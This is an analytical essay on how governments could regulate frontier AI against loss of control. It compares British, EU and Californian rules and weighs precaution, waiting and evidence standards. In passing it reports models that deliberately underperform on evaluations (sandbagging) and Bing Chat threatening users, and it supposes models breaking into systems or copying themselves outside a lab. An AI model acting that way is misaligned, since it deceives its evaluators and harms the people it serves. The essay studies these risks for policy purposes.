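*Guardrails for growth*, the November report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules. The table compares them with the laws of the EU and California.

| Gap in Britain | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
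| Definitions of acceptable harm, and risk thresholds | Companies set them under the code | The act defines catastrophic risk, but not how much is acceptable |
| Legal power to get access to models | Yes | No |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Outside evaluators, under the code | Companies describe how they use assessors |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | Partial | Companies assess and report internal risks |
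| Safety evidence before release | A report to the AI Office | A published summary by the time of release |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Yes | Yes, but narrow |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | Yes | No |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Liability and redress | Mostly left to other laws | Mostly left to other laws |
| Protection for whistleblowers | An existing EU directive applies | Yes, for safety staff |

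Neither California's law nor the EU's does much about the irreversible release of a model's weights. California's incident reports and the EU's power to recall a model work best while the developer still controls it. The committee is particularly worried about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights says Britain may need five approaches at once: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Some would help with loss of control more than others. Criminal penalties deter people, so they don't help when an AI system does something nobody intended. Digital rights would mostly help people treated unfairly by automated decisions. The committee found the existing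 law on this problem patchy, with no single body to coordinate regulators.

The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious proposal for domestic law. British employers already have a similar general duty to keep workers safe as far as is reasonably practicable, and courts and inspectors have spent decades working out what that means for scaffolding or chemicals. They would have almost no such examples for frontier AI. The duty would still have one advantage over California's law, because a developer could not meet it simply by following its own weak framework.

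### Cost, delay, foreign rivals and loose definitions

The cost of reporting looks small for the companies covered. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company just over California's $500 million revenue threshold and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. The added cost is lower still because, according to SB 53, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Cost is a better argument against rules that cover small companies, which is why California gives them fewer duties.

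Delay is a stronger objection to licences than to reports. SB 53 lets a company publish its report on the day of release, so it adds almost no delay. A licence requirement might delay a useful model, or a safer version of a model already in use. A law could allow urgent corrections immediately and set a deadline for other decisions, but an overworked regulator may then approve models it hasn't properly examined.

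Slow laws also have a drawback. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. By February, the AI Security Institute had found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every five months. At that pace, models would be completing tasks about 12 times as long when the measures started (2^(18/5)).

Many opponents of regulation argue that it will hand the lead to foreign rivals, especially those in China, where the government's safety framework is not a law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concedes that most developers of advanced models are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. But the EU applies its rules to any company that puts a model on its market, wherever the company is based. A developer could respond by keeping its best models out of Europe, and a state that wants those models has to weigh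 that risk. The argument about rivals is strongest against a pause by one country alone and much weaker against a duty to tell the government when a model has broken into someone's systems, because reporting takes a few days of staff time and doesn't slow research.

Loose definitions matter more as the rule gets stricter. Reason argues that the Sanders and Casar bill is so broad that it would criminalise AI systems already in use. A reporting law that covers a harmless model by mistake only creates unnecessary paperwork for its developer, but a ban that does so takes away a product people rely on and may expose someone to prosecution. Casar's narrower ban would at least specify the activity that worries the AI Security Institute, but it would still have to distinguish a model that builds its successor from one that helps an engineer fix a bug. Anthropic's AI, which already leads part of the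 company's research, falls somewhere between the two.

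## How much evidence should a government need before it acts?

People who want licences for frontier AI and people who want only reporting requirements often agree on the facts but disagree about how strong the evidence of a danger must be before a government restricts something useful. Environmental regulators have argued about this since at least the 1970s, when West Germany adopted a forerunner of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against a possible harm before it is proven.

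### A weak principle and a strong one

The 1992 Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference on the environment, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government that accepts this may still decide to do nothing, as long as uncertainty isn't its only reason.

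About 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle, in which whoever proposes an activity, "rather than the public", bears the burden of proof. A developer would then have to show that its model was safe before releasing it. Under the weak version, a government could require incident reports before anyone had shown that a model can escape control.

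Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak version as a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty. He rejects the strong version because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against risk forbids them all. Self-driving cars illustrate the problem. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. Suppose driverless cars would halve that number, but officials kept them off the roads until manufacturers had proved it. Nearly 20,000 more people would die in each year of delay, so the strong principle would forbid the delay as well as the cars.

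Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people ignore some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they worry more about unfamiliar dangers than about familiar ones that kill more people.

Defenders of the strong precautionary principle reply that it doesn't demand certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that a company would have to show safety only up to an agreed threshold. A company that can sell a product until someone else proves it harmful has a reason not to investigate the harm itself. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argues that shifting the burden of proof pushes companies to research the dangers of their products.

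Medicines regulators already require companies to prove that a drug is safe before selling it, and new drugs still reach patients. But those regulators accept clinical trials as evidence, and nobody has a comparable test for loss of control. Until someone develops one, requiring the developers of very capable models to prove safety would amount to a ban, and a government that wants a ban should argue for it openly.

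### Precaution for catastrophes only

Sunstein himself proposed two narrower principles, one for irreversible harm and one for catastrophic harm, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under the first, when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. Under the second, they should take special precautions when the worst case is catastrophic. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies a similar principle of Sunstein's to AI and concludes that this principle would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat.

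However, focusing on the worst case can lead to poor decisions. Under the "maximin" rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option is worth either 7 or 6 points, and the other either 15 or 5. A decision-maker following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of eight points to avoid a possible loss of one.

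The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody can estimate the odds reliably.
- People care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threat is realistic.

Loss of control meets the first condition, unlike self-driving car crashes, which people can count. Its worst versions would clearly be unacceptable. Whether the threat is realistic enough is debatable, since Uuk and his co-authors rated the evidence only "weakly plausible".

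The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because someone with an illness that AI might help to cure cares a great deal about those gains. But how much people would give up depends on the precaution. Patients would lose almost nothing from a duty to report break-ins by AI models, while a worldwide ban on advanced models might deprive them of a treatment. Gardiner's conditions can therefore support the reporting duty without supporting the ban.

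A precaution can also lead to catastrophe. If one careful country paused development, a less careful one might take the lead. Daniel Steel, another philosopher, would reject a precaution if the version of the precautionary principle used to justify it also counts against it, and then choose the least burdensome of those that remain. Disconnecting a test environment from the internet easily meets this standard, but a pause by one country might not, depending on how far ahead that country is and what its rivals would do.

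### What is it worth to wait?

Economists have studied the same problem as a question of timing. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when a decision can't be undone and better information may arrive later. A government that lets a company clear a forest this year can't use what it learns next year about the forest's value. It should therefore set a higher bar for clearing the forest than a comparison of expected costs and benefits would suggest.

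Both sides of the AI debate can use the argument for waiting, because a government can wait before regulating or make developers wait before releasing a model. Collingridge's advice implies that the choice depends largely on which mistake is easier to undo, imposing a reporting duty too early or allowing the release of a model's weights.

A simple example shows when it pays to wait before regulating. Suppose that acting now costs 10 and prevents the harm. There is a 5% chance that the harm is real, in which case it would cost 1,000. If the government waits and the harm is real, a warning comes in time with probability *q*, and the government then pays 10 to prevent the harm. Without a warning, it loses 1,000. The expected cost of waiting is:

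0.05 × (10*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*))

Waiting costs less than acting now, which costs 10, only if the chance of a timely warning, *q*, is above about 81%. Waiting costs 25.25 if that chance is 50%, and 5.45 if it is 90%. So even though the harm has only a 5% chance of being real, the government should act now unless *q* is above that threshold.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Waiting is cheaper if *q* is above |
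|---|---|
| No change | 81% |
| The harm has a 10% chance of being real | 91% |
| The harm has a 1% chance of being real | 0% |
| The harm would cost 10,000 | 98% |
| If the harm isn't real, there is a 20% chance of a false alarm that costs 10 | 85% |
| The rule also blocks benefits worth 20, whenever it starts | 41% |
| An early rule has a 40% chance of failing, but a later one always works | 40% |
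| Early and later rules both have a 40% chance of failing | 68% |

The case for waiting is much stronger if an early rule would work badly. If an early rule blocked benefits worth 20 and had a 40% chance of failing, the expected loss would be 50, the same as from ignoring the danger. Opponents of early regulation therefore have a better argument when they criticise a particular rule than when they only say that the harm is unlikely. In the original example, the low probability of harm is enough on its own to justify waiting only if that probability is 1% or less.

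Waiting is also more valuable if officials expect to learn how to improve the rule. If a later rule would fail as often as an early one, the government gains less by waiting, and the threshold for *q* rises from 40% to 68%.

A government can also raise *q*, the chance of a timely warning. Suppose a reporting duty costs 1 and raises *q* from 50% to 90%. Waiting with the duty in place costs 6.45 in total, compared with 10 for acting now and 25.25 for waiting without it. The government's best option is then to adopt the reporting duty now and hold back the more expensive rule.

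A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords report that called fears for human existence exaggerated but noted the lack of early-warning indicators for a rapid spread of dangerous capabilities. Even with a good indicator, the warning might come too late if Parliament still had to pass a law and then wait years for it to take full effect, as with self-driving cars. A government that already has the power to stop a release can wait longer for evidence before it acts.

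### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations and leaves the choice between these risks to governments.

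Some researchers, politicians and investors want strong evidence before governments adopt restrictive rules. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, says that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" to justify "highly committal policy". When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to first understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

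In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that setting too high a standard of evidence for action can stop a government from getting it. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. A government that knows little about a risk can have reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that same ignorance is grounds for adopting a process rule that will produce information.

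Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025. Britain, Canada and the United States had each adopted only one, a government AI institute. California has since added several through SB 53.

They also argue that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. One of their examples is a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This shows that people can abuse the argument, but not that they are doing so now. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and nobody has comparable evidence about loss of control.

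Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta. Those ties are a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, though it could still be right.

The two sides have become closer on process rules. Bommasani and a slightly different group wrote in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as respond to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, alongside observed harm. The remaining disagreement is mostly about expensive or restrictive rules, such as licences and bans.

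The evidence a government needs before adopting a rule should depend on what the rule costs. Suppose a government has to choose now and can't expect a warning. If the harm would cost 1,000, a fully effective rule that costs 10 is worth adopting when the chance of harm is above 1%, but an equally effective ban that costs 500 is worth it only when the chance is above 50%. Sunstein suggests a similar scale, in which weak evidence might support more research, stronger evidence might support public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might support regulatory controls.

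Scientists use a different standard. They usually try hardest to avoid false positives (reporting effects that don't exist), while a regulator may have more reason to fear false negatives (missing real dangers). In the example, a false alarm wastes 10, while a missed warning costs 990 more than timely action would have. The government could therefore tolerate up to 99 false alarms for each real harm it prevented. That tolerance disappears if each false alarm closes a valuable business or blocks a medical treatment.

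Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the downside of process rules "practically negligible". One of their 15 goals would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which could lead to large damages awards. Large volumes of documents might also help the companies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that people submit to American regulators, describes the danger of "information capture", in which companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of information.

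### Does a lack of evidence mean safety?

When nobody has observed a danger, it may not exist, or people may have looked in the wrong way. Finding nothing is stronger evidence of safety when the search was more likely to detect the danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If testers find no sign of it with a test that would detect it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If the test would detect it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 4%. If nobody runs a test, the chance remains 5%.

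Many AI tests are poor at predicting how a model will behave in use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, researchers trained models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. But their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so an official who saw only those scores would have missed the problem.

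Evidence can also exist without reaching the public. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft dealt with the problem but never published a report on its cause. They also quote legal advice warning companies that if engineers describe a product's dangers in emails, an opposing lawyer could use those emails in court. A company that follows such advice may have few records of the dangers its engineers have noticed.

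A run of successes can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch, in 1986. If each launch had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen 39% of the time (0.9⁹).

People who fear a catastrophe can't treat every reassuring result as a measurement error. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, argue that estimates of the risk from very capable AI aren't meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. This is a fair objection to anyone who confidently puts the risk at, say, 5%, but it is a weaker reason for inaction, since a government without a reliable estimate doesn't know that the risk is small either.

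Both sides could make their positions easier to test. Supporters of precaution could state which tests would persuade them to relax and how likely those tests must be to detect the danger, and opponents could state which results would persuade them to regulate. More research won't settle the argument if no possible result would change someone's view.

### Do future risks distract from present harms?

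Governments may also hesitate because they fear that work on uncertain dangers will distract from harms already happening. In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes its dismissal of existential risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

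Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Hoes says in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" take attention away from present problems.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which a frightening headline pushes other worries out of people's minds. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, and it can't show what happens inside a government. A survey participant can be very worried about both biased hiring software and human extinction, but an agency with 40 inspectors that assigns ten to frontier models has only 30 left to check hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments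 leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

There is little evidence about institutions, but the *International AI Safety Report* provides a small example of present harms losing space. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition left these subjects out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, although a separate United Nations panel is meant to consider AI's broader effects. Britain's analysis of chronic risks did the opposite, covering bias and fraud but omitting loss of control.

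Even where present harms get less attention, talk of catastrophe may not be the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that such talk draws attention away from present harms by increasing hype and investment. It offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then made people more worried about existential risk.

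Work on present and future harms can also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI already does to politics and society could make other existential risks worse. A single reporting system could receive both complaints about a discriminatory lending model and reports of an AI agent that had broken into a company. But an expert on lending discrimination may not be able to test a model's hacking ability, so a government worried about distraction should hire additional staff for frontier models rather than reassign the people who handle present harms.

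### Committing early and deciding later

A government can adopt part of a policy now and leave the rest until it knows more. One way is a trigger rule, which fixes the response in advance. A review clause requires officials to re-examine a law by a certain date. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

AI companies' safety frameworks already contain voluntary trigger rules, known as if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues found that these commitments differ in the risks they cover, the capability levels they set and the actions that follow, and that there is little evidence of how well they work.

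A legal trigger could help people who disagree about a danger agree on a policy. Someone who thinks that models will never become able to copy themselves and survive outside a laboratory should expect a rule about such models to impose little burden, because it would never take effect. Politicians can also agree on the response before they know which company it will affect.

A trigger for government action can easily come too late. If a safeguard takes 18 months to put in place and a capability doubles every five months, the trigger has to be set at about one-twelfth of the dangerous level. If the regulator has staff and legal powers ready and needs only one month, the trigger can be set at about 87% of that level. Preparing the response in advance therefore lets a government wait for much better evidence.

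Triggers also fail when the measurement is unreliable. A company might avoid a test that would activate an expensive duty, or split its work to stay below a compute threshold. Experiments have found models that underperform in evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. Using several measurements and letting outsiders run the tests would make a trigger harder to evade. An official would still need the power to act when the measurements disagree.

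Review clauses are more flexible because officials can consider evidence that nobody anticipated. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk uses need changing. But a review may accomplish nothing if no one has to act on it. California's legislature, for instance, is free to ignore the yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions. A law could require a minister to accept or reject each recommendation publicly by a fixed date. That would make it harder to avoid deciding, though it wouldn't guarantee a good decision.

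Expiry dates address the fear that a bad early rule will last forever, because supporters have to win another vote to keep it. But they can also end a useful policy, or fail to end one that was meant to be temporary. American wage insurance closed to new groups of workers when its legal authority lapsed, even though it seems to have worked. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

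A review clause suits a reporting duty better than an expiry date does, because the duty imposes little burden and its reports supply evidence for later decisions. There is a stronger case for putting an expiry date on a ban on training very capable models, because the ban might block large benefits. But if the ban lapsed while the danger was unresolved, a developer could release a model that nobody could recall. The legislature could reduce that risk by voting on renewal a year before the ban was due to expire, which would leave time to write a replacement.
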